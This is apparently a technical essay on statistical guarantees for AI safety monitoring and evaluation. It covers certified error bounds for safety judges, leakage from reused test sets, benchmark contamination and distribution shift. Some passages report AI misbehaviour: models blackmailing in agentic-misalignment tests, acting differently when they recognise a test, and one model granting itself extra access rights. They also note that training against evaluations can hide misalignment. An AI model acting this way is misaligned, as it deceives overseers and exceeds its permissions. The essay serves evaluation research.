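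Ordinary LoRA had a lower test error in every case, yet its certified limit was always 100%. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from LoRA-GT as generally small. That is fair for most models on BeaverTails, but on Egida two of the Qwen3Guard judges made about twice as many errors with LoRA-GT as with LoRA. On Aegis, the error of the smaller Llama Guard rose from 11.8% to 28.2%. (The comparison slightly flatters LoRA, because the study reports whichever LoRA setting did best on the test set.)

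The length of the adaptor affected the certificates more than the size of the underlying model did. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and error measure. The best degree of rounding depended on the amount of data. Using 2 bits per number gave the tightest certificates on average on the two small benchmarks, where saving bits mattered most, but 4 bits did better on the two large ones, where the extra errors from coarse rounding outweighed the savings.

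The study also certifies upper limits on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label, counted as 0 or 1. This score matters when a system blocks responses above some probability threshold. The certified limits were between 0.129 and 0.160 on BeaverTails and between 0.307 and 0.337 on Egida. A judge that always answered "50%" would score 0.25, so the Egida certificates don't rule out that the judge's probabilities are worse than that constant answer.

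### When a held-out set is better

Lamb and colleagues compared their PAC-Bayes certificates with held-out bounds by setting aside 0.1% to 50% of the training data. When the held-out share was small, the certificate was tighter by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became tighter once the share reached about 10% on these two benchmarks and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other.

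These shares are only about 80 examples on Egida, 130 on OpenAI Moderation and 290 on Aegis. A developer who can spare that many labels is usually better off holding them out.

The study's test data support this. Egida has 196 test examples, and the LoRA-GT version of the smallest Qwen3Guard got 33 of them wrong. The exact binomial bound from those results is 22%, compared with 36.7% from the 792 training examples. Holding out data also lets the developer use ordinary LoRA, which got only 17 wrong. Even after a correction for picking the best of six LoRA settings on the test set, the bound for the ordinary LoRA version is about 15%.

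Accepting a looser bound makes more sense when all the labelled data has gone into training and new labels are unavailable or very expensive. For example, an expert panel might have labelled a few hundred examples for a new safety policy, and the judge may need all of them for training. The compression bound still holds, even if the developer compared many settings on the same examples. The code only has to record the chosen setting, which takes 10 bits if there were 1,000 to choose from.

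Lamb and colleagues also want to explain why some judges generalize. A held-out bound does not depend on the adaptor's length, so it cannot be used to study the role of simplicity. This gives researchers a good reason to prefer the compression bound, but a safety team mainly needs to know the error rate.

Choosing a judge by its certificate can mean choosing a less accurate one. In one experiment, Lamb and colleagues chose among nine LoRA-GT settings for the smaller Llama Guard, either by the tightest certificate or by the lowest error on a 10% validation split. On Egida, the judge chosen by certificate had a certified error limit of 39.4% and a test error of 20.4%, while the one chosen by validation had a limit of 56.8% and a test error of 16.8%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the two methods gave similar test errors, 21.7% for the certificate and 20.9% for validation. An earlier version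 of the study, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Safety Monitoring*, suggests that certifiable oversight may naturally favour simple adaptations. If a regulator required such a certificate, developers might choose simpler adaptations even when they are less accurate.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate puts an upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with the human labels, but not on how often the generator, the model whose responses the judge checks, misbehaves.

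The bound also applies only to one source of prompts and responses. Between certification and deployment, the generator must keep the same weights, decoding settings (which control how it samples words) and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the distribution of user prompts must not change. That distribution may include jailbreak attempts, as Egida's does, but their mix must stay the same.

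The BeaverTails certificates therefore cover judges that read responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model released in 2023. The Egida certificates cover judges that read a mixture of responses from ten models, and they don't apply to any one model alone. If each model supplied a tenth of the responses, a judge could be wrong about every response from one model and still have an overall error rate of 10%.

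A new generator needs a new certificate even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the judge has learned to catch blunt harmful instructions, and the new generator presents the same instructions as fiction. The formula gives the same limit because the judge's code and its error on the old examples are unchanged, but the judge may now miss most of the harmful responses.

Lamb and colleagues would recertify an existing judge by running it once on a labelled sample from the new source. An ordinary split-sample bound is enough for this, because the judge is finished and the examples are fresh. With 1,000 new examples, Hoeffding's slack is 3.9 points, compared with about 18 if the bound also includes the 80-bit adaptor. A compression bound becomes useful only if the developer fine-tunes the judge on the new examples.

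Some information about the generator does follow from the judge's certificate. Every harmful response is either flagged or an error by the judge, so

generator's failure rate ≤ share of responses flagged + judge's error rate

If a judge with a certified error of 16.9% flagged 1% of responses, the generator's failure rate could still be as high as 17.9%. That bound is too loose for rare failures. A tighter estimate requires the judge's true and false positive rates, as in the method of Feng and colleagues. A certificate for overall error does not separate these rates, and a useless judge can have a low certified error when failures are rare. If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that never flags anything is wrong only 1% of the time.

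### Prompts as short descriptions

A developer can also adapt a model by changing its prompt, and the bound then needs a complexity term for the prompt. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use a language model as the prior. The complexity term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model gives the prompt, so it is smaller for natural wording than for strange wording. They searched for text prompts that turn CLIP, a model that matches images with text, into an image classifier. On ImageNet, a standard set of images in 1,000 categories, the bound on the error rate was 32%, within 6 points of the test error. The best earlier bound they list that also used a prior chosen without the data was 93%.

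That result relied on a very large training set. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the same idea on hate-speech detection with at most 160 examples per prompt. They first gave the prior model a short description of the task, which made relevant prompts more probable. The selected prompt, "Is this hate speech?", took 17 nats to encode and had a test error of 11.2%, with a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. A much longer prompt, chosen only for its training accuracy, took 83 nats to encode. As with the fine-tuned judges, its bound was vacuous even though the classifier worked fairly well, with a test error of only 14.1%.

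### Bounds on next-token prediction

Compression bounds for whole language models concern next-token prediction. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), one of the earliest useful results, gave an upper bound of 96.17% on a small model's next-token error, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, obtained bounds for models with billions of parameters by storing each weight in 4 bits. In a typical case, the certified gap between training and expected loss is about 1.8 nats per token, when the training loss is around 2.

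*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current bounds. A "student" model generates possible training texts, and a "teacher" model selects which ones the student trains on. The code records only these selections, so it is short when the two models nearly agree. This method produced useful bounds for models with up to about a billion parameters, and the bounds tightened as models grew. For a model with 247 million parameters, the certified gap was 0.26 nats per token. That model predicted single characters from a set of 96, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1.8. The guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher or a model trained in the ordinary way.

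None of these bounds limits how often a language model misbehaves. Finzi and colleagues note that their bound covers only how well a model predicts individual tokens in contexts from the training text, and that the quality of generated text may matter more. A deployed chatbot instead continues from its own earlier words. A single harmful answer also barely changes an average over billions of tokens.

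## What happens when the held-out prompts are reused?

A split-sample bound holds only if the test prompts did not influence the model. Developers can easily ensure this the first time they run a safety test, but they often run the same test many times.

The simplest kind of reuse is choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the developer scores each on the same 1,000 prompts. If the checkpoints fail independently of each other, they have ten failures each on average, but the best one typically has only four or five. A developer who releases it and reports its score will understate the failure rate by about half. (Real checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts, so luck separates them less.)

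The developer may also read the failed responses and change the training to prevent them. The next score then partly measures how well the changes work on those particular prompts. The prompts, or close paraphrases, can also get into the training data, for instance when someone posts them online and a web crawler collects them.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that choosing from a fixed list is the easy case. The developer can divide δ by the number of candidates, as with several kinds of harm. Adaptive reuse, where earlier scores influence what the developer tries next, is harder because the full list of candidates then depends on the test set. Dividing δ by the number tested is therefore no longer enough.

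### What each leaked bit costs

Dwork and colleagues solve this by counting the possible records of what the developer has learned. Let S be the test set, and let y be a record of everything about S that has reached the people and programs building the model. If y is k bits long, it has at most 2^k possible values. (From here on, k counts bits, not failures.)

Now fix one value of y. A developer with that record would build some particular model, M_y, without any further information about S. Hoeffding's bound therefore applies to M_y as if S were fresh:

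P(R(M_y) − score(M_y) ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The released model M is one of these 2^k models, and S determines which one. Its score can be misleadingly low only if the same is true of at least one model on the list. Adding up the probabilities gives

P(R(M) − score(M) ≥ ε) ≤ 2^k × e^(−2nε²)

Each leaked bit doubles the limit on the probability that the bound fails. To keep that limit at δ, the developer must widen the bound to

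R ≤ score + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The table gives the result for 1,000 prompts at 95% confidence. The last column applies the same correction to the exact binomial limit.

| Leaked bits | Amount added to the score | Exact limit if no prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.37% |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.99% |
| 20 | 0.092 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 50% |

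A score on 1,000 prompts has 1,001 possible values, so it takes about 10 bits to record. Two scores take about 20 bits and ten take about 100. The Hoeffding version of the bound becomes vacuous at about 2,900 bits. These figures allow for the worst case, where the developer uses all k bits to find the luckiest of 2^k models. Someone who looks at ten scores mainly to check for software bugs would probably weaken the guarantee much less.

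A tester can reveal less information by giving coarser answers. Telling the developer only whether the failure rate was below 1% reveals at most one bit per test, and less on average if most tests pass. SparseValidate, one of two procedures proposed by Dwork and colleagues, answers yes or no and shuts down after a fixed number of failed checks. With 100 checks and a limit of three failures, there are 166,751 possible records, so the answers reveal at most 17.3 bits instead of 100. This reduces the amount added to the score from 0.19 to 0.087.

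The formula closely resembles the compression bound for fine-tuned judges, but the developer needs to describe only the information released from the test set, not the model or its adaptor. Evaluation is therefore one of the few settings where a developer can use an information-theoretic bound on a very large model. The information term is zero for fresh prompts and positive for reused ones. The developer can limit it by controlling who sees the results, without measuring anything inside the model.

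### Max-information

The length of a record can greatly overstate what it reveals. A long report might consist mostly of random noise, for example. Dwork and colleagues therefore define the max-information between S and Y, the developer's random record, as the smallest k for which

P(S = s | Y = y) ≤ 2^k × P(S = s)

for every possible test set s and record y. Seeing the record can then make no test set more than 2^k times as likely as it was before. If a score would be misleading with probability at most β for a model chosen without looking at S, that probability is at most 2^k β for the model actually chosen. An approximate version of the definition ignores exceptional cases with a small total probability, which the developer adds to the result.

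Mutual information gives a much weaker guarantee than max-information because it is an average. Suppose a misleading score would have a one-in-a-million chance if the model were independent of the prompts. One bit of max-information can raise that chance to at most two in a million, but one bit of mutual information can raise it to about 2.5%.

Max-information adds up when a developer uses the test set several times, but processing the results afterwards cannot increase it. Differentially private procedures also have low max-information. For 1,000 i.i.d. prompts, a procedure with a privacy parameter of 0.05 has at most 5.5 bits of max-information, apart from cases with a total probability of 1%. This bound does not depend on the length of the procedure's output.

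### Thresholdout

The other procedure, Thresholdout, uses differential privacy to answer many questions from one held-out set. The developer has full access to a training set but can query the held-out set only through the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Set a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget for the number of times the developer may overfit. Add random noise to the threshold.
2. Take a question from the developer, such as a model's failure rate, and compute the answer on both sets.
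3. Compare the difference between the two answers with the noisy threshold, after adding fresh noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is no larger, return the answer from the training set. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the difference is larger, return the held-out answer plus noise, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
6. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

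Most answers therefore reveal very little about the held-out set. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

They illustrated the danger of ordinary reuse with artificial data. The training and held-out sets had 10,000 examples each, and every example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both. The analyst then built a simple voting rule from up to 500 of them, starting with those most strongly correlated with the label in the training set.

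With 500 attributes, this worthless classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on both the training set and the held-out set. That figure is an average over 100 repetitions, with a standard deviation below half a point. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the estimated accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes were weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

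The experiment also shows how conservative the bound from counting bits is. The held-out set was used for one yes-or-no test on each of 10,000 attributes, so it leaked at most 10,000 bits. With 10,000 held-out examples, the bound allows an error of up to 59 percentage points, but the actual error was about 13.

Thresholdout's formal guarantee is hard to use at the scale of a safety test. With the theorem's constants, a developer who wants answers to 100 questions, all accurate to within 10 points with 95% confidence, and sets an overfitting budget of one needs about 1.4 million held-out prompts. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiment than the proof requires and say they did not intend the theorem's values for direct use. If the developer needs only an upper bound on the final model's failure rate, 100 pass/fail answers reveal at most 100 bits, and about 3,600 prompts are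 enough for the same 10-point margin.

### Leaks that are hard to count

The calculation works well when a computer controls access to the test set and returns a fixed number of bits. It becomes much harder once people read the transcripts. A 300-word transcript stored as plain text takes about 14,000 bits, so even one transcript could exceed the 2,900 bits at which the bound for 1,000 prompts becomes vacuous. The reader will pass on far less to the model, but nobody knows how much less. The theorem requires a limit on everything the reader could have passed on, including vague impressions that influence decisions months later.

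One solution is to restrict what the reader can do. If a separate team reads every transcript but can only choose one of 16 fixes written in advance, its choice leaks at most 4 bits. Another is to have developers read failures from one set of prompts and reserve a second set for scoring.

When a benchmark enters the training data from the web, even the amount of text the model saw about it is unknown. The model might have seen every prompt along with a good answer, or only a passing mention of the benchmark's name. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, note that outsiders cannot verify the absence of overlap when a model's weights are closed, so whether there was any overlap is often unknown. Developers can search their own data for matching runs of words, but this misses paraphrases. In one experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, training on rephrased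 test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level on the affected benchmarks.

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by what reaches the model:

| Type | What the model gets | What a private test set does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test items, in any wording | Prevents it |
| Derivative | The documents from which someone wrote the items | Does not prevent it |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event that the items ask about | Does not prevent it |
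| Distributional | Many items with the same pattern | Does not prevent it |
| Acquired | The answers, which an agent finds during the test | Does not prevent it |

The taxonomy mainly concerns capability tests with right answers. For safety tests, the distributional type is probably the most important of those that can still occur when the test set is private. Training on thousands of prompts in the style of a safety test leaks no bits about S if it uses no information about the actual test prompts. The bound remains valid, and the model does have a low failure rate on P_eval. But the developer has improved the model on P_eval in particular, so the score may be less informative about other kinds of prompts.

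Published test materials may also help a model recognise that it is being tested. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* finds that test recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly external ones with public materials.

### How much reuse has changed scores

Dwork and colleagues cite the ImageNet image-recognition competition as a case where researchers adaptively reused a held-out set many times. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure. Existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. However, improvements on the old set came with even larger improvements on the new one, whereas one would expect smaller improvements if researchers had been fitting the old set. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were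 slightly harder, not because of adaptive reuse.

This result may be too reassuring, because image classifiers didn't learn from the open web in the way language models do. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early warning from 2023, when GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

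In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them newly written. All ten did worse on the new prompts than on the public ones, by at least 6.5 points. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public benchmarks. That is plausible, but the new prompts also differed in kind. Many disguised harmful requests as business or research tasks, which might be harder to detect even for a guardrail that hadn't trained on the benchmarks. With only 145 new prompts, each accuracy also has a margin of error of about 8 points. In the study, the public scores poorly predicted accuracy on the new prompts, but the results don't show how much of the gap came from contamination.

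A cleaner comparison would use public and private prompts from the same pool. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has this structure. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and the organisers split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test. MLCommons lists 12,000 prompts per language in each. If the split was random and the prompts are independent, a model with an underlying failure rate of 1% on both halves would rarely have scores more than 0.25 percentage points apart. A larger advantage on the public half would be good evidence that the developer had fitted the model to it.

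A train-test split within one dataset can still leak if the items are too similar. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tests small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It leaves out a public dataset on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because all its items share one template and the train-test label leakage is 53.6%.

The most direct evidence on safety training comes from Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. The company's agentic misalignment evaluation places a model in scenarios where it could, for example, blackmail someone. Researchers trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in the evaluation. Its misalignment rate on the evaluation fell, but its results on automated audits kept out of training did not improve. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially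 reducing it. Other training material, including fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour even though it looked nothing like the evaluation.

This is distributional contamination in a safety test, and it shows that keeping the exact prompts out of training is not enough. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have perfect scores on the agentic misalignment evaluation. In a later study, Anthropic wrote new scenarios in simulated workplaces and other settings and still found concerning behaviour in leading models. The researchers were searching for failures, so the study doesn't provide a failure rate to compare with the old score, but it shows that a perfect score on the old test left problems undiscovered.

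### Limits on reuse

Some laboratories report limits on how they use evaluations in training. In its April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not train directly against its alignment audits or its monitors for deployed models. It excludes public alignment datasets from training using canary strings, unique markers that let a filter find and remove copies. It also says it built no clones or near-clones of its alignment evaluations for training.

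Anthropic acknowledges that the results still influence training indirectly. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed test that reproduces it and try fixes against that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that differs from both the test and the original audit. For Mythos Preview, the company added training environments after early internal use revealed problems such as the model giving itself extra access rights. It developed these environments without checking them against any evaluation and deliberately made them different from its evaluations. Anthropic concludes that the risk of overfitting is low.

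These rules address the most damaging kinds of reuse, and they are a good response to the experiment on ethical dilemmas. However, Anthropic's account omits how many times staff consulted each evaluation and how much detail they saw, so a reader can't calculate k. The calculation matters less for monitoring deployed models, because new conversations keep arriving and the developer isn't reusing a fixed set.

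Google's report on its first Gemini models (HackerNoon's *Gemini - A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models*) describes two kinds of tests. The development team uses some to improve the model during training. A group outside that team runs "assurance evaluations" on strictly held-out data, usually at major milestones, and passes back only high-level findings. In effect, this keeps k small, although a finding written in prose has no fixed length. OpenAI writes some alignment tests after training ends, so they are fresh for that model, but they are no longer fresh for the next model once staff have read the results.

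Benchmark organisers face the same problem when they let developers practise. The online practice test described in MLCommons' *Technical Users* uses the same private grader as the official test and about half of the full prompt set, chosen at random. Suppose those are 6,000 of the 12,000 official prompts, and a developer receives an exact score from each of 20 practice runs. The scores would leak about 250 bits, and Hoeffding's bound would add 8.6 percentage points to the official score instead of 1.1. If each run returned only one of five grades, the bound would add 3.8 points.

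Truong and colleagues point out that outside testers who run a model through a company's servers send the company every prompt, which it could log and later use in training. In August 2026, Google and several partners piloted a way to prevent this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a secure computing environment in which the evaluator cannot see the weights of a Gemini Flash Lite model and Google cannot see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the prompts came from unpublished sets belonging to MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

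If the environment is secure, the prompts cannot enter Google's training data through the test, and Google's staff cannot read the transcripts. The main remaining leak is what the evaluator reports back, which is much easier to count. Each exact score Google received on 1,000 prompts would still leak about 10 bits.

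## How far does a guarantee stretch when deployment prompts differ?

Keeping the test prompts secret protects the score as an estimate of R_eval, the failure rate on the evaluation distribution. It does not bring R_eval closer to R_deploy, the failure rate on the prompts that users send. Several theorems bound the difference between the two rates, but each requires a measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

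Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the outcome for any given input the same. A difference between test and deployment prompts fits this definition if the model is finished and both the model and the grader treat any given prompt the same way in testing and in use. This condition would fail if, for example, the developer changed the sampling settings at launch. It can still hold for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, because the clues that reveal the test are part of the prompt.

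### Three inequalities

Let f(x) be the probability that the grader flags the model's response to prompt x. Then

R_deploy − R_eval = Σ [P_deploy(x) − P_eval(x)] × f(x)

where the sum covers every possible prompt. Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the worst case is a model that always fails on prompts that are likelier in deployment and never fails on the rest. The sum then equals the total variation distance (TV), so

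R_deploy ≤ R_eval + TV

The second inequality uses KL divergence. Replacing each prompt with its pass/fail label cannot increase the divergence between the two distributions, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. The labels behave like two biased coins, and the divergence between the coins is at least 2(R_deploy − R_eval)², as in the proof of Hoeffding's bound. Therefore

R_deploy ≤ R_eval + √(KL/2)

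The third uses the density ratio, w(x) = P_deploy(x)/P_eval(x). The deployed failure rate is the average of w(x) × f(x) over evaluation prompts. If w(x) is never more than B, then

R_deploy ≤ B × R_eval

The table applies all three to a model that fails on 0.1% of evaluation prompts.

| Measure of difference | Value that allows a deployed rate of about 5% | Value needed to keep the deployed rate to 0.2% |
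|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.005 | 0.000002 |
| Largest density ratio | 50 | 2 |

A KL divergence of 2 in a million is tiny. Test and deployment prompts would differ by that much if 50% of test prompts and 50.1% of deployment prompts were in English and the prompts were otherwise alike.

Failure rates near 5% are possible in the first and third rows. With a total variation distance of 0.05, 5% of users might write in a language that no test prompt uses, and the model might fail every one of them. With a density ratio of 50, one kind of request might make up 0.1% of the test and 5% of deployment, and account for all the failures.

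In practice, the developer has only a sample from P_eval. After 1,000 clean prompts, the exact 95% upper limit on R_eval is 0.3%. A total variation distance of 0.05 then allows a deployed rate of up to 5.3%, and a density ratio of 50 allows up to 15%. More test prompts would lower the 0.3% but would not change the distance between the distributions.

The square root makes the KL bound needlessly loose for rare failures, for the same reason as in Hoeffding's bound. Suppose KL(P_deploy‖P_eval), which is infinite if deployment contains prompts the test never could, is 0.005. Using the exact KL divergence to compare the two failure rates as coin flips then lowers the limit on the deployed rate from 5.1% to about 0.56%. Keeping that rate to 0.2% requires a divergence of about 0.0004, which is roughly 200 times as large as the table's figure but still very small.

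*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) gives a formula that combines the KL and density-ratio bounds. For any t above 1,

R_deploy ≤ t × R_eval + KL(P_deploy‖P_eval) / ln t

The first term treats t as the largest density ratio, and the second allows for prompts whose true ratio exceeds t. In the same example, the best t is about 3.4, which gives a limit of 0.75%.

### Missing prompts and surplus prompts

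The best bound depends on how the test differs from deployment. The table compares two cases in which the test otherwise matches deployment exactly. The evaluated failure rate is again 0.1%, and the KL columns use the square-root bound.

| Difference | Total variation | KL(P_eval‖P_deploy) | KL(P_deploy‖P_eval) | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test lacks a kind of prompt that makes up 5% of deployment | 5.1% | 16.1% | Vacuous | Vacuous |
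| Half the test consists of attacks that no user sends | 50.1% | Vacuous | 59.0% | 0.2% |

In the second case, the total variation distance is large, at 0.5, but every deployment prompt is at least half as likely in the test as in use. The failure rate in deployment can therefore be at most double the rate in the test. Developers can add attacks to a representative test without weakening the guarantee much, as long as they keep a good share of ordinary prompts.

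In this simple form, the total variation bound is always at least as tight as either version of the KL bound. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows that total variation also gives a tighter bound than several other common divergences. In one of its examples, a model learns the bias of a coin from ten tosses and then predicts a second coin. As the second coin's chance of heads approaches zero, the KL bound on the gap rises above 1 and becomes vacuous, while the total variation bound remains useful.

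### The information-theoretic transfer bound

The mutual-information bound of Xu and Raginsky assumed that seen and unseen prompts came from the same distribution. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning*, remove that assumption. In the notation used here, their bound is

E[L_deploy(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ √(2σ² × (I(S;W)/n + KL(P_eval‖P_deploy)))

Here S comes from P_eval, and L_deploy(W) is the model's average loss in deployment. The first term inside the brackets comes from reuse or leakage, and the second term comes from the difference between the evaluation and deployment distributions. Wu and colleagues point out that the second term does not vanish as n grows.

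The proof, which Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022) write out in an extended version, follows Xu and Raginsky's, except that the imaginary prompts, which are independent of the model, come from P_deploy. For a single prompt Z, the KL divergence between the real situation and the imaginary one splits into

I(W;Z) + KL(P_eval‖P_deploy)

P_eval comes first because the developer computes the score on evaluation prompts and the comparison prompts come from deployment.

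With a fixed model, fresh prompts and a pass/fail score, the mutual information is zero and σ is 1/2, so the bound becomes √(KL(P_eval‖P_deploy)/2), which is the second inequality. The information-theoretic bound therefore adds nothing for a fixed model beyond what the distance between the two distributions already gives. For a fixed model, the bound also holds with KL(P_deploy‖P_eval), because total variation is symmetric and KL divergence in either direction bounds it.

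Which direction is used still matters when the divergence is finite in only one. Wu and colleagues require every prompt possible in the test to be possible in deployment too, and the surplus attacks in the table violate this requirement. Wu and colleagues also give a bound based on total variation that doesn't require this.

The transfer bound is more useful when the developer has reused the prompts. The safety filter with a rounded cutoff contained at most 6.9 nats of information about its 1,000 training prompts. If the harmful prompts in deployment differed from the training prompts by a KL divergence of 0.005, the bound on the average gap would rise from 5.9% to 7.7%.

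### Estimating the distance from samples

A developer who has prompts from both sources, even ungraded ones, can show that the distributions differ. The method is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and test it on fresh prompts. Its true positive rate is the share of deployment prompts that it labels "deployment", and its false positive rate is the share of evaluation prompts that it labels the same way. Both are probabilities of one event under the two distributions, so

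TV ≥ true positive rate − false positive rate

If a classifier labelled 90% of deployment prompts and 20% of evaluation prompts as "deployment", the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions would be at least 0.7, before allowing for sampling error. A language model that can distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts is such a classifier, so its measured detection rates give a lower bound on this distance.

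In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) subtract a margin for sampling error from their estimate of the distance, so that it exceeds the true distance with at most a chosen probability. They also show why the usual classifier cutoff of 50% can miss a small difference. In their example, 99% of the second distribution is identical to the first, and the other 1% comes from a different distribution. On 10,000 points from each, a classifier with a 50% cutoff labelled 48.5% of the second set and 48.8% of the first as "second", so it detected no difference. With a 70% cutoff, the figures were 0.75% and 0.13%. The resulting estimate of 0.6% is reasonably close to the true distance of just under 1%.

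This kind of difference matters a great deal for safety. If 1% of deployment prompts are unfamiliar and a model fails on all of them, a model with an evaluated failure rate of 0.1% would fail about 11 times as often in deployment.

A guarantee needs an upper bound on the distance, and samples do little to provide one. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) notes that a classifier's error rate gives the exact distance only if the classifier is the best possible one. If a classifier can't separate the two sets, the sets may be similar or the classifier may be poor.

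Better classifiers don't solve this. Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that, for continuous data, any 95% upper limit on total variation distance that is valid for all distributions must equal 1 at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the two distributions are identical and the samples are very large. Two finite samples of continuous data almost never share a point, so we can't use them to rule out the possibility that the distributions have no overlap.

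Text is discrete, so two users can send the same prompt, but long prompts rarely repeat. Hore and Barber cite results that, with K possible prompts, estimating the distance between the evaluation and deployment distributions takes many more than K/log K samples. Testing whether the distributions are identical or a fixed distance apart takes on the order of K^(2/3) samples. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 ten-word prompts, so this test would need about 10^20 samples.

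KL divergence is no easier to estimate from samples. According to *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), samples can't guarantee a large lower bound on it without further assumptions, even when one of the two distributions is completely known.

One way around the problem is to compare the distributions less finely. Hore and Barber add the same random noise to both before measuring the distance. This "blurred" distance does have useful upper bounds, though they can weaken when the data have many dimensions. A developer could apply it to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of each prompt. But a small blurred distance limits the change in failure rate only if the noise hardly affects whether the model fails, which is doubtful for jailbreaks because they may depend on exact wording.

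*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes another approach, which measures only the differences between distributions that matter to a restricted class of models. For one finished model, the only difference that matters is the change in its failure rate. Measuring that change requires graded responses to deployment prompts, which could be used to estimate the deployment failure rate directly, so the distance would be unnecessary.

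### Reweighting the test prompts

A developer who can estimate the density ratio for each test prompt doesn't have to assume the worst ratio everywhere. They can correct the score by importance sampling, as they would for a test that deliberately oversamples risky prompts, but here the weights have to be estimated because nobody set them in advance. A classifier that distinguishes test prompts from deployment prompts can provide the estimates. If it has seen equal numbers of both and correctly gives a prompt a 98% chance of coming from deployment, the density ratio for that prompt is 0.98/0.02, or 49.

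*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses this method to predict a language model's score on a new benchmark from its results on existing ones. The method assumes that every prompt that could appear in the new benchmark could also appear in the existing ones. When that assumption fails, the estimate can be badly wrong with no visible sign. In the case where the test is missing 5% of deployment prompts, every test prompt has a weight of 0.95, so reweighting would lower the estimate from 0.1% to 0.095%, even though the true rate could be 5.1%.

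Unequal weights also waste data. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which equals n when all the weights are the same. Suppose that only ten of 1,000 test prompts are of a kind that makes up half of deployment. Those ten have a weight of 50, the other 990 have a weight of about 0.5, and the effective sample size is about 40.

Even an effective sample size of 40 is too optimistic when no failures are observed. Forty prompts without a failure would give a 95% upper limit of 7.2% on the failure rate. But ten prompts of the important kind without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on that kind, and so up to 13% overall. The effective sample size describes the variance of an average, so it can mislead when the failures might all lie among a few heavily weighted prompts.

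The loss is modest when the two sets are similar. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reweights benchmark questions to compare language models fairly. The effective sample size was typically about 90% of the actual size. It fell below half in only five of 120 comparisons, though the lowest was 14%.

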